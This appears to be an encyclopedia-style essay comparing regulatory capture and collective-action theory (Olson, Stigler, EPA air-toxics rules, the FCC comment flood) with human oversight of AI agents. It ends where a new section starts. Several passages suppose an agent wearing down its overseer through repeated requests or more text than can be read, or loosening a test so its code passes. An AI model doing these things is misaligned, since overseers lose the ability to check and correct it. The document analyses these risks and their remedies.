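# Attention asymmetry between tireless AI agents and part-time human overseers

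## The theory of concentrated and diffuse interests

An attention asymmetry is a lasting difference between how much attention a party and its overseer give the same matter. An overseer is any person or body with the authority to approve, stop or correct what another party does, such as an agency that regulates banks, a board that supervises managers, or an engineer responsible for a piece of software. Students of politics have long studied this imbalance. It has become a practical concern in computing because of AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction along the way. An agent repairing a program can read files, run tests and retry failed steps all night, while the engineer responsible for it goes home, has other projects, and checks the results when there is time.

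An AI agent can work on a matter without stopping, while its human overseer looks in only occasionally. Economists and political scientists have studied a similar imbalance between industries and the public since the 1950s. In their terms, a small group has a concentrated interest in a decision when each member has a large stake in it, and a large group has a diffuse interest when each member has a small stake, even if the total is large. Their main claim is that the small group tends to win, often without bribery or secrecy, because no one else stays involved.

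One way to apply this work to AI is to treat AI companies as the concentrated interest. Along these lines, Dickinson (2026) argued in *Law Proofing the Future* that the biggest technology firms will probably end up shaping the laws meant to restrain them. A different comparison puts an AI agent in the industry's place and the agent's supervisor in the public's. It holds only in part, since a lobby consists of people with interests of their own.

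### Why five firms outwork a hundred million people

The basic argument comes from *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the American economist Mancur Olson. Olson argued that self-interest does not necessarily lead people with a common interest to act together. Most earlier scholars had assumed that such people would. When a campaign succeeds, every member of the group benefits, including those who did nothing for it. Economists call this kind of benefit a collective good. In a large group, one member's help makes no visible difference, so a self-interested member leaves the work to others. The others reason the same way, and nobody does the work, even if everyone agrees that it is worth doing.

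Suppose a proposed rule would give five firms $20 million each and cost 100 million people $1.50 each. The firms would gain $100 million and the public would lose $150 million, a net loss of $50 million. Suppose also that a $5 million campaign for or against the rule would shift its chance of adoption by 50 percentage points. That shift is worth $10 million to each firm, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign even if the other four refused to help.

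In principle, campaigning is a better bargain for the public than for the firms. A campaign against the rule would be worth $75 million to the public and cost each of 100 million people five cents. But no single contribution would decide the outcome, each person would benefit even if only others paid, and collecting the money would cost well over five cents per person. The firms therefore campaign unopposed, and the rule probably passes even though the total loss exceeds the total gain.

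Olson called the firms a "privileged" group, in which at least one member gains enough to bear the whole cost alone. He called the public a "latent" group, so large that no member notices whether any other contributes. Between them are "intermediate" groups, where no member would pay for everything but each can see who is shirking, and the group may or may not act. *Collective Action* (Olson, 2008), a later summary, illustrates how group size dilutes the benefit. Each of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit of acting for the group, and each of a million members gets a millionth. Industries tend to be small groups. Olson cited an earlier count of 421 American trade associations in metal products, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members.

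Two of his illustrations are about overseers. The shareholders of a large corporation have the legal power to dismiss managers who run it for their own benefit, and as a group they would gain from doing so. But a shareholder with a tiny fraction of the stock who tried to remove the managers would probably fail, and even if the attempt succeeded, nearly all of the gain would go to the other shareholders. Managers of widely held companies therefore have a freedom that managers who answer to a few large owners do not have.

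The other illustration is the large meeting, where each participant knows that studying the papers carefully will hardly affect the decision, and so doesn't do it. Olson supported this with research by the sociologist John James, who found that in one large bank the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the bank's secretary said that committees there should be small when action is the aim. Still, the reasoning applies to supervising AI agents by adding reviewers, because each extra reviewer gives the others a little more reason to assume that somebody else has read the file.

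An agent working on one assigned goal has no such partners to wait for. The closest case in Olson's book is a "group of one", his term for a single large firm with a political interest unique to it. He thought there was little doubt that such a firm would act on that interest.

### When attention is worth its cost

Eight years before Olson's book, the economist Anthony Downs had applied similar reasoning to what voters know. As Carrigan and Coglianese restate the point in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, voters have a say in policy but little incentive to learn about proposals or to press their views on them. That also leaves them badly placed to punish politicians who harm them. This is usually called rational ignorance, because voters could inform themselves but would gain too little to justify the effort.

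Both arguments come down to one condition. A party attends to a matter when its stake, multiplied by the change in outcome that its attention would bring, exceeds the cost of attending. In symbols,

s × Δp > c,

where s is the stake, Δp is the change in the probability of the outcome the party wants, and c is the cost of attending. In the example above, a citizen has a stake of $1.50. If a letter to the agency shifts the odds by one in a million, writing it returns about a ten-thousandth of a cent. Even a citizen whose letter was certain to settle the matter would gain only $1.50, which is poor pay for an evening with a draft regulation.

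The supervisor of an AI agent can fail the same test for another reason. Suppose an engineer must approve an agent's actions one at a time, one action in 10,000 would do $10,000 of damage, and a careful check would always catch it. Each check saves $1 on average. If it also takes $2 of the engineer's time, it is sensible to skip most checks, even though the engineer has far more than $1.50 at stake. But the engineer can learn the one-in-10,000 rate only by checking, and the rate may change when somebody gives the agent a new task or installs a new model.

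A lobby follows an issue closely because it has a large stake in the outcome, whereas an AI agent does so because attention takes it little effort. Which remedies can work depends on this difference.

Suppose a year of lobbying costs $600,000 and raises the chance of a favorable decision by five percentage points. Lobbying is then worthwhile only if the prize exceeds $12 million, so officials could deter the lobbying by cutting the prize from $20 million to $10 million, for example by making a subsidy smaller. If an AI agent can do the same work for $600, the break-even prize falls to $12,000, and lobbying remains worthwhile after the same cut. (These figures are invented; only their proportions matter.) Shrinking the prize is therefore a reasonable defense against a lobby but a much weaker one against an agent.

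The remaining options are to make repeated requests less worthwhile for the agent or to support the overseer. Fees and limits on submissions make it harder to keep trying, and a firm rule that a refused request stays refused makes repeating it pointless. An automated reviewer, a model that checks an agent's actions in place of a person or before one does, reduces the work of oversight. A standing advocate, an office that continuously represents a diffuse interest before a decision-maker, pays someone to keep watch. All of these have drawbacks, and automated attention helps the overseer only if the overseer sets it up and has grounds to trust it.

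### From attention to regulatory capture

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, applied this line of thought to regulation in 1971. He treated regulation as a product that industries buy with votes, campaign money and jobs, whereas many economists at the time held that governments regulate to correct market failures. In Carrigan and Coglianese's summary, the state has four things to sell: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restraints on substitute products (or help for complementary ones), and fixed prices. Stigler expected firms to prefer barriers to subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it.

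His evidence was thin. He found, for instance, that American states in the 1930s set stricter limits on truck weight where railroads hauled freight over short distances and so competed most directly with trucks. He took this as a sign of the railroads' influence. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter later pointed out that states with long rail hauls may instead have had looser limits because they had fewer people per square mile for heavy trucks to endanger.

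Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, turned the argument into a formal model in 1976 and softened it. In his version, a regulator wants political support from everyone who can give it, including consumers, and so settles on a compromise that leans towards the industry without giving it everything. This regulator is more believable than Stigler's, and the balance can shift when consumers start paying attention.

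James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, sorted politics into four kinds according to who bears a policy's costs and who gets its benefits.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: two organized sides fight, as employers and unions do over workplace safety | Client politics: the beneficiaries organize and the payers hardly notice, as with licenses that keep newcomers out of a trade |
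| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics: someone must rouse the public against an organized opponent, as with car safety and pollution | Majoritarian politics: neither side has a special reason to organize, as with broad public pensions |

The five-firm rule is an example of client politics. Kiesling's *What is Regulatory Capture?*, following Wilson, defines this as politics in which most or all of the benefits go to one fairly small interest. Olson's argument is strongest in such cases. It explains much less about a fight between two organized industries, where both sides will be represented.

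Client politics is also where writers most often suspect regulatory capture, the steering of a regulator's decisions towards the regulated party's interest and away from the public's. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whose 2006 review is a standard reference, defines capture as a process by which firms influence and manipulate the authorities that are supposed to supervise them, as reported in *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a stricter test, because people allege capture whenever regulation disappoints them. Under this test, anyone who alleges capture should give a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

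They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime, from weak capture, where influence reduces the benefits of regulation but doesn't eliminate them. They suspect that weak capture is common. Their requirement of intent is awkward to apply to AI agents, because an agent could wear down its overseer without having anything that counts as intent.

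There are three main ways to influence an overseer. The most familiar is reward, which in crude cases is a bribe but more often is campaign money, an agency budget that depends on fees from the firms the agency regulates, or the prospect of a better-paid job in the industry.

Concentrated interests can also gain influence through information. Information capture occurs when a regulated party supplies so much information, or such a large share of it, that the overseer cannot check it independently and must either trust it or give up. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, blamed information capture in the United States on Congress and the courts, which never required anyone to filter what goes into an agency's files. Agencies must consider every submission, so participants do better by sending too much than too little.

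The third route to capture is a shared outlook, in which an industry somehow brings regulators to think as it does. Engstrom (2013) contrasted this with the classic account, in which capture follows from unequal stakes and the difficulty of organizing. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, traced the process in banking. As ProMarket describes his account, regulators more readily adopt positions from people "whom they perceive as being in their in-group", people of higher status, and people they know socially.

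One of Kwak's examples shows how little a burst of outside attention can achieve. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, proposed two rules to free those banks from many state laws. It received more than 2,700 letters. Excluding form letters, the great majority opposed the rules, including most of those from every category of respondent except one within the banking industry. The agency adjusted some details but kept the core of the rules. Kwak was cautious about what this proves, because a fair-minded official at the time could have believed that uniform national rules would make credit cheaper. He later conceded, in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), that regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient cause.

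Of these routes, information depends most directly on an imbalance of attention and applies most easily to AI agents. An agent can produce more text than its supervisor can read without having money to offer or friends in the office. It is less clear whether a shared outlook applies. A supervisor who has read an agent's explanations every day for months may come to see the work as the agent describes it, but the evidence from banking concerns human friendships and status, so relying on it here would be rash.

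### Police patrols and fire alarms

Overseers cannot watch everything, and the usual terms for how they cope come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984). The paper argues that Congress can supervise government agencies in two ways, according to Magazinnik's summary in the MIT course *Introduction to the American Political Process*. In police-patrol oversight, members and their staff look for problems by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress makes it easy to complain, for example by giving citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge an agency in court, and then waits for complaints.

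McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators will prefer to respond to complaints ("fire alarms") rather than inspect agencies themselves ("police patrols"). Other people do the work of watching, and legislators can take credit for answering a complaint, whereas they would spend most of their time on patrol on matters that no voter cares about. They concluded that a Congress that holds few inspections has not abandoned its duty. Rachel Augustine Potter, a political scientist who has studied how agencies write rules, objected that this account is too static, because agencies respond to the procedures Congress sets for them, move first, and can use procedure to protect the outcomes they want.

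The condition for paying attention also applies to whoever raises an alarm, since they must first notice something, and noticing takes effort. The five firms in the example would complain at once about an unfavorable draft, but none of the 100 million people with $1.50 each at stake would. A system of alarms therefore conveys the complaints of concentrated interests more reliably than those of diffuse ones, and the overseer, hearing mostly from one side, may take the other's silence for consent. Those who do complain also have reasons to exaggerate or withhold information, so someone still has to check their complaints.

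Both methods have counterparts in the supervision of AI agents. An engineer who reads a sample of an agent's logs every morning is on patrol, while one who waits for a customer or a colleague to report a fault relies on alarms. Alarms take little of an overseer's time, and they work when harm is quick and visible. But they lengthen the detection delay, the time between the start of unwanted activity and an overseer's recognition of it, because the harm has to reach someone before anyone reports it. Some actions go unreported, at least at first, because they hurt nobody who would notice, as when an agent loosens a test so that its own code passes.

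### When diffuse interests win

Consumer-protection laws and limits on pollution grew quickly in the United States in the decade after Olson's book appeared, even though industries fought them. Olson's theory, taken without qualification, predicts few such laws and hardly any such limits. A few years later, the deregulation of airlines, trucking and natural gas removed the barriers to competition that Stigler thought firms valued most.

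Trumbull (2012), in *Strength in Numbers*, used such episodes to make the fullest case against the theory, with studies of several industries in several countries. He argued that diffuse interests win quite often and that industry has had less power than people think over farm policy in Europe and drug policy in the United States. In his view, the hard part of influencing policy is legitimation, or persuading legislators that one's aim deserves to prevail, and organization matters less. Activists, regulators and sometimes firms form what he called legitimacy coalitions around a public purpose, such as protection from harm or wider access to goods. These coalitions can defeat an industry that has a large budget but can't appeal to such a purpose.

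Wilson's answer was the policy entrepreneur, a person who takes up a diffuse interest out of conviction or to advance a reputation or career. Ralph Nader is the standard example. His 1965 book on dangerous car design helped bring about a federal safety law the next year, despite resistance from one of the country's strongest industries. Entrepreneurs fit the condition for paying attention better than they seem to. Nader had a far larger stake in car safety than an ordinary driver because he had made it his work, and publicity greatly increased the effect of his effort.

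Money also matters less when both sides have it. In a large study of lobbying in Washington, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources had little relation to policy outcomes. One likely reason, noted in the Cato Institute's review of their book, is that businesses often oppose one another and coalitions mix firms with citizens' groups. In Wilson's terms, many of those fights were not client politics.

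Olson expected concentrated interests to do worse on broad questions. A single industry can win a tax loophole because it is normally the only organized force on that issue. On matters that divide the whole country, it faces unions, farmers and professional bodies, and he noted that American business as a whole had failed to stop progressive taxation or the growth of social welfare. He also described how a large group can stay organized by giving members something that outsiders cannot have. Farmers who joined the American Farm Bureau got priority access to advice from government agricultural agents, and membership reached 466,000 by 1921. Criticism led to limits on this arrangement, and by 1933 membership had fallen to 163,000, even though the organization's lobbying had become more useful to farmers. The collapse of farm incomes in those years must account for part of the fall, but Olson's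 argument also implies a decline.

Diffuse interests do best when a question is broad and public, when a scandal or a determined person has drawn attention to it, and when some organized party has its own reasons to take their side. A vote on a car-safety law can meet all of these conditions. The decisions that follow a law's passage seldom do. Officials must decide which measuring method counts, what a technical term covers, and how long a plant has to comply. These decisions are numerous and dull, and officials make them over years, long after reporters have stopped covering the law. The theory should therefore hold best for decisions of this kind.

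## EPA air-toxics rules: influence by constant participation

In the 1990s and 2000s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote many technical rules on toxic air pollution, and few people outside the affected industries followed them. Congress had amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 to require more than 100 of these rules within a decade. Each covered one kind of industry, such as coke ovens or boat building. For each rule, the agency had to find the plants that already polluted least and base the limits on their performance. Existing plants generally had to do at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12%.

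The rules benefited everyone who breathed the air, but their costs fell first on a limited number of firms. Wilson calls this pattern entrepreneurial politics, in which the public does well only if someone takes up its cause.

### How an agency makes a rule

A federal agency usually starts a rule by gathering information and drafting a text, which can take years. It then publishes the draft as a proposal and invites written comments from anyone. The comments go into a docket, the official file of submissions that an agency or court must handle before it decides. The agency considers the comments, revises the text, and publishes a final rule with an explanation. People who still object can ask the agency to reconsider or ask a court to overturn the rule.

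The comment period is the most open part of this process. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) drew attention to what happens before and after it. While drafting a rule, agency staff may meet or call anyone they like, and they don't have to record these contacts in the docket. Courts have unintentionally made this early stage more important. If a final rule differs too much from the proposal, a court can require a new round of comments, so agencies try to settle nearly everything before they publish the proposal. Cary Coglianese interviewed EPA staff and the people who deal with them. One company official told him about spending some nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, which the company gave to the agency before the agency had really begun its own work.

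The other chance to influence a rule comes after it is final, when those who sue can negotiate with the agency's lawyers in private. Coglianese followed a rule on wood preserving that drew comments from 267 individuals and groups, only three of which sued. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had won several points during the rulemaking but stayed out of the lawsuit, and the litigation undid some of those gains.

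### Ninety rules, contact by contact

Wagner and colleagues examined 90 air-toxics rules that EPA issued from 1994 to 2009, nearly all the rules of this type. They chose EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting gifts, bribes and job offers, so if its rules still favoured industry, the rulemaking procedure was a more likely cause than weak officials.

EPA had logged many early contacts in its dockets, though the law did not require it to. Law students sorted the entries by date, type of contact and affiliation. They also read EPA's published replies to the most significant comments. For each change a commenter requested, they recorded whether it would weaken or strengthen the rule and whether EPA agreed to it. The table compares industry with public-interest groups, which are nonprofits that represent diffuse interests such as clean air.

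| | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal, average per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments on the proposal, average per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of rules on which the group commented | 100% | 48% |
| Rules on which the group petitioned or sued after publication | 16 | 11 |

The gap is widest before the proposal, when industry had about 120 informal contacts (letters, calls and meetings) with EPA for every one by a public-interest group. The article's text gives a ratio of 170 or more, which does not match its own averages. EPA itself started more than a third of the informal correspondence. Its formal requests for information from firms produced another 86 exchanges per rule. The pre-proposal stage lasted almost four years on average, whereas the comment period typically lasted 60 to 90 days.

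Fifty-two percent of the rules received no comments from public-interest groups. The public still had some representation on some of these rules, because state regulators commented on 72 of the 90. In a sample of 35 of those 72, states that took a clear position mostly wanted more protection, though they often disagreed with one another.

Comments raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and EPA changed the rule in response to about 13 of them. Of these changes, 83% weakened the rule. EPA turned down about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Rules with more industry comments had more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56.

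The figures on changes are less reliable than the counts of contacts. Their general direction is probably right, but the exact percentages deserve little weight. The students often disagreed about how to classify a change, and their agreement score fell to 0.36 for changes that favored the public-interest side, against a target of 0.75. EPA also seldom named the commenters behind a request, so the researchers assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry. The method could not distinguish small concessions from large ones, although fewer than 20% of the changes concerned only deadlines or paperwork.

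EPA revised 70% of the rules at least once after publication, and those rules averaged five revisions each, mostly without public comment. It is hard to know who prompted the revisions, because the researchers found no petition or lawsuit for at least half of the revised rules.

Public-interest groups had put much of their effort into suing EPA over missed deadlines. Courts ordered the agency to issue 66 of the 90 rules by a fixed date after such suits, which the researchers believe came mostly or entirely from these groups. Deadline suits are cheap and nearly always succeed, because the main question is whether the agency missed a date. They were a sensible choice for groups with few staff, since large industrial sources of air toxics had been practically unregulated before 1990 and almost any rule was an improvement. But an agency in a hurry relies more heavily on whoever already has the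 data, so the suits may have brought the rules sooner and made them weaker.

Industry commented more on rules with annual costs above $100 million, as Olson's theory predicts, but public-interest groups did not. The public-interest groups commented more on rules in the news, averaging 9.7 comments on the 12 rules that major newspapers covered and 1.35 on the rest. About 60% of that coverage appeared after the comment period had closed, so reporters may have been following the groups instead of alerting them. In nineteen years the newspapers ran 32 articles on individual rules in the set.

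### How volume becomes influence

Wagner's account of information capture, published a year before the count of contacts, explains how this much participation could shape a rule without bribes or sympathetic officials. Courts have sent rules back because an agency failed to answer a significant comment, but Wagner found no case in which a court rejected a rule because its explanation was too long or too technical to follow. A party can generally sue only over objections it raised during the comment period, so a careful lawyer raises every conceivable one. The agency's lawyers can't predict how strict the judges will be, so they respond with equally exhaustive explanations. Even for a minor rule, EPA typically writes more than 100 pages of replies to comments.

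All this reading is expensive, but a trade association can spread the cost over firms with millions of dollars at stake. A small environmental group has to justify the expense to donors, who may not see why the chemistry of a storage tank matters. As the record grows, participating costs the group more and is less likely to change anything. Once the group drops out, the agency hears objections only from industry, and only industry can credibly threaten to sue. The agency then often finds it quicker to concede a technical point than to defend it.

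The submissions in Wagner's account may all be accurate and relevant, unlike a flood of mass or fabricated comments, and no one has to intend the result.

Wagner's main example is a rule on storage tanks at large chemical plants. EPA required most tanks to have tightly sealed lids. To check for leaks, it asked for a visual inspection by a company employee once a year, although it could have required continuous monitors or regular tests with a handheld detector. The inspection records stayed at the plant. A firm that found a faulty seal had 45 days to repair it and could grant itself two 30-day extensions.

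The tank requirements were part of a larger rule with more than 100 disputed issues. Twenty-two companies and industry associations participated in the storage-tank portion, along with two public-interest groups and four states or associations of state regulators. The final document ran to 223 pages and more than 195,000 words, but EPA did not explain anywhere in it why the checks were so lenient. Wagner suspected that the other participants could not keep up with so many disputes, or that the agency conceded on inspections to win agreement on other issues. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses. A weak provision passed without visible objection, and it is unclear who wanted it.

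### Influence or correction?

Research on other agencies also finds that business gets more of what it asks for. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on 40 little-noticed rules from four agencies between 1994 and 2001. It compared what each commenter requested with what changed between the proposed and the final rule. Business sent 57% of the comments and public-interest groups 6%. Only business comments influenced the final rules, and their influence grew with business's share of the comments. This is firmer evidence of who gets what they ask for than the air-toxics study, because the requests could be traced to the people who made them, while the air-toxics study had to assume who wanted what.

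The evidence is mixed. Marissa Golden's earlier study of eight rules found that agencies generally resisted major changes and, when they did make changes, tended to side with a proposal's supporters over its critics.

Even if businesses consistently got what they wanted, that alone would not prove capture, because they may know more than the agency. One EPA official told Coglianese that the agency brought companies in early to avoid writing ridiculous rules "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating." In a 1999 rule that covered synthetic fibers, companies objected that a steam treatment suitable for one production process would contaminate the material in another, and EPA agreed. A change like this weakens a rule on paper but may only correct a mistake.

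The correlation between industry comments and weakening changes has a similar problem. Weakening changes also increased with the number of public-interest comments, even though environmental groups were very unlikely to be asking for weaker rules. Wagner and colleagues attributed this to both sides commenting more on the same rules. If so, a contentious or badly drafted proposal could produce both the industry comments and the changes. The law also gives agencies a reason to weaken proposals, regardless of who asks for changes. Deleting a requirement is less likely than adding one to force a new round of comments, so an agency that wants to finish a rule will find it easier to weaken the proposal than to strengthen it.

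EPA might also have begun with stricter proposals than it wanted, expecting to bargain. The researchers doubted this, because courts judge each objection separately and give no credit for an overall compromise, and because the agency could not foresee how many objections it would have to meet. But the researchers could not test the idea directly because they had no access to the earliest drafts.

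Carpenter and Moss's test for capture helps determine how much we can conclude from the evidence. The Clean Air Act gives an unusually good account of the public interest because Congress specified how strict the limits had to be.

The best evidence that EPA departed from that standard comes from the courts. Environmental groups successfully challenged five of the six air-toxics rules that reached a judgment. Among other things, EPA had repeatedly declined to limit pollutants that most plants had not already found ways to control, which the law did not allow. But Wagner, in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* (2012), found that courts reviewed only 8% of the 90 rules, and groups with little money presumably sue over the rules they think they can beat. The rules that courts didn't review may have been better, or may have had equally serious faults that nobody could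 afford to litigate.

Industry's intent is easier to show, since firms plainly wanted cheaper rules and made a serious effort to get them, with 84 informal contacts per rule. However, there is no comparison with the rules EPA would have written without their involvement. Party politics seems an unlikely explanation, since EPA was, if anything, more willing to weaken rules after industry comments under President Clinton than under President George W. Bush. This evidence supports a fair case for capture in a handful of rules and a strong case for lopsided influence in the rest.

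Any capture was probably weak, since the rules did some good. *A Retrospective Study of EPA's Air Toxics Program* examined five of the most expensive rules from 1995 to 2000. Printing and publishing plants and pulp and paper mills made important cuts in toxic emissions between the publication of their rules and the compliance dates, although the mills' cuts were smaller than EPA had expected.

### Shorter filings, open logs and stricter courts

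Wagner wanted courts to consider who had taken part in making a rule. If participation had been broad and balanced, judges would defer to the agency. If one side had dominated, judges would examine the rule closely when an underrepresented group sued, and defer even more than usual when the dominant side sued. Agencies would then have a reason to seek out missing groups, and a trade association might even want its opponents to take part. Wagner suggested that imbalance might begin at a ratio of four, ten or 25 to one, and the air-toxics comments averaged about 15 to one.

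She acknowledged that participants could get around this in several ways. A group might hold back its comments to get a more favorable hearing in court later, and firms might move more of their lobbying to the drafting stage, where it would not count. She therefore wanted agencies to log contacts at every stage of a rule. She thought judges could try the approach bit by bit before Congress wrote it into law.

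Her account also suggests limiting what participants may send. Appeals courts restrict a brief's page count, margins and type size, so lawyers have to choose their best arguments, while agencies accept filings of any length. Wagner argued that both participants and agencies should condense material before passing it on. She did not say how much is too much and expected trial and error to settle it. A page limit would save staff time, but it could exclude a correct but complicated objection, and an industry with ten trade associations could split one long comment into ten short ones.

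A more modest reform is to require logs of contacts before a rule is proposed and after it is final, which Wagner and colleagues thought might help at little cost. Experience so far suggests that logs alone don't do much, since EPA had already recorded thousands of early contacts in the air-toxics dockets and the imbalance was still there.

The White House budget office, which reviews many draft rules, is a similar case. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, researchers could use a database of outside groups' meetings with the office's reviewers. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, analyzed more than 1,500 rules that went through this review and found that rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups did.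 Neither case properly tests disclosure, because there is no matching set of rules with secret contacts. Still, a log, including an AI agent's, is useful only to someone with time to read it.

Attention from Congress may do more to limit interest groups' influence. In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, a separate study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, Yackee (2006) found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention, while attention from the president had no such effect. But members of Congress have many other duties. They sent EPA 46 letters about only 16 of the 90 air-toxics rules, and the researchers found no sign of a hearing on any of the 90.

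Wagner's more expensive suggestion was for the government to appoint advocates or ombudsmen for otherwise unrepresented interests. They could examine every rule, including those that no environmental group had the staff to read, and check whether the agency had weighed the health benefits as well as the costs to industry.

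## Comment floods at the FCC and the South Coast air regulator

Industry shaped EPA's air-toxics rules with detailed comments that the agency had to answer. Docket flooding relies instead on volume, sending officials more submissions than they can examine one by one, whether or not the submissions contain anything they could use. In 2017 a flood reached the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting, telephone and internet service. In 2025 a much smaller one reached the board that sets air-pollution rules for greater Los Angeles. The FCC already had a plan, and the flood probably did not change it. The Los Angeles board's part-time members split 7–5, so modest pressure could have changed the outcome.

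### Twenty-two million comments on net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers must treat all data the same. Obama-era rules barred providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal those rules and invited comments from April 27 to August 30. It received 21.7 million comments online, compared with nearly four million when it last considered the subject in 2014.

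Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* used software to score how similar the comments were, and counted any two that scored at least 0.95 out of 1 as the same. By that measure, only 6% of the comments, or about 1.3 million, were unique. Seven texts made up 38% of the total. Six of them opposed net neutrality, but the most common one, submitted 2.8 million times, supported it.

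The FCC's website was supposed to confirm each commenter's email address, but Pew could find definite signs of that check for only 3% of comments. Nearly 17,000 comments gave "Net Neutrality" as the author's name. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second. In May the FCC announced a one-week pause to give its decision-makers "a period of repose", but more than 93,000 comments from that week still ended up in the docket.

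A duplicate comment can be genuine. Groups on both sides offered form letters on their websites, and a person who signs one presumably agrees with it. A fabricated comment uses the name of someone who never agreed to it, or who doesn't exist. Software can find duplicates from the text alone, but proving fabrication usually takes an investigator who can obtain records and question people.

Letitia James, the attorney general of New York, published the results of such an investigation in May 2021. According to an Associated Press report (Arbel, 2021), nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, and they came from both sides.

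| Origin of the fake comments | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by Broadband for America, an industry group | More than 8.5 million | For repeal |
| One 19-year-old in California | More than 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unidentified source, often with foreign mailing addresses | More than 1.6 million | Against repeal |

Broadband for America, whose members included AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its campaign, which also produced half a million fake letters to Congress. That comes to about 47 cents per message. Olson's theory predicts that an industry would pay for such a campaign, but not that a teenager would nearly match its output. By 2017, sending comments in bulk had become cheap enough for someone with little money at stake to do it.

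The industry group hired marketing firms called lead generators, which collect people's contact details. Most of the comments were supposed to come from people who had signed up for other offers. Law & Crime reported that a request to oppose net neutrality would appear beside these offers, which included discounted children's movies and free trials of "male enhancement" products. Instead, the firms copied names and addresses they already had and claimed that those people had agreed to comment. One firm used details that thieves had stolen in a data breach. One comment used the name of a man who had been dead for seven years.

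Three of the firms, which had also worked on more than 100 other advocacy campaigns, agreed to pay a total of $4.4 million and change their practices. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, so she did not find that they had broken New York law. But she criticized the campaign's organizers for ignoring warning signs. The organizers were also overseers, because they had hired the firms, and they paid for large numbers of comments without checking how the firms produced them.

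The flood probably did not persuade the FCC, whose chairman, Ajit Pai, had proposed the repeal himself. In internal documents, the industry described its aim as giving Pai "volume and intellectual cover". One broadband executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote that Pai should be able to talk about the large number of comments on his side. The comments were therefore meant at least partly for an audience outside the agency.

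The commission also did not follow the comments that people seem to have written themselves. The Root's *#NetNeutrality* reported on a study by Ryan Singel, a fellow at Stanford Law School, which found that 99.7% of the unique comments favored net neutrality, but the FCC repealed the rules. People who write their own comments are not a cross-section of the public, so the figure is a poor measure of national opinion. It does suggest that the commission did not decide by counting comments.

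The flood consumed attention because roughly four million genuine comments were mixed in with the fakes, and anyone who wanted to know what the public thought had to separate them first. The attorney general's findings came more than three years after the repeal, too late to help the officials who had to read the docket.

### How a professional staff handles a mass campaign

EPA also receives mass comment campaigns. Steven Balla, a political scientist at George Washington University who studied more than 1,000 of them with several colleagues, described to a congressional committee how the agency handles them (Balla 2020, *Fake It Till They Make It*). When EPA staff identify a campaign, they create a single record with the number of comments, one example and the sponsor's name, if they know it. They usually mention the campaign once in their published replies and answer all of its comments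 together. When a company submits a detailed comment, they answer each argument separately.

Balla concluded that the campaigns neither made rulemaking more democratic nor overwhelmed the agency. About three-quarters of the campaigns came from environmental groups, labor unions and progressive organizations, which often represent diffuse interests. Mass campaigns are one of the few ways such groups can submit more comments than industry, but volume alone gains them little at EPA.

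GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019), a summary by one of Balla's co-authors, compares 720 mass campaigns with 417 comments from companies and organizations on 21 rules that EPA proposed between 2012 and 2016. EPA acknowledged about four-fifths of each group, but it cited the comments from companies and organizations an average of 14 times each and the campaigns an average of three times each. The campaign letters averaged 223 words, and senders often wrote little beyond whether they liked the rule.

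The researchers also compared what commenters asked for with what the EPA changed, looking at five features of each rule: the entities it covered, the substances it covered, the outcomes it required, when it took effect, and how firms had to monitor and report. Organizations' requests matched the changes 42% of the time, and mass campaigns' requests matched 26% of the time.

Some of that gap may come from what each side requested rather than from how EPA treats form letters. The campaigns by supporters of regulation mostly asked for stricter rules, while regulated companies asked for fewer requirements or later deadlines, and an agency can usually loosen a proposal with less risk of having to restart the rulemaking than if it tightened it. A match between a request and a change also doesn't prove influence, since EPA may have already intended the change. Still, the study gives little reason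 to think that the number of comments alone changes a federal agency's decisions.

Comment campaigns may have more effect through elected politicians than directly on an agency's lawyers. *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a study of public pressure in rulemaking, reports that larger campaigns tend to coincide with more involvement by members of Congress, and that coalitions with more members of Congress on their side are more likely to win. Both patterns could simply reflect the importance of the issue. But drawing in politicians is often the purpose of a campaign, and Yackee found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention, which also suggests that agencies notice that attention.

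### Twenty thousand emails to a board that expects a handful

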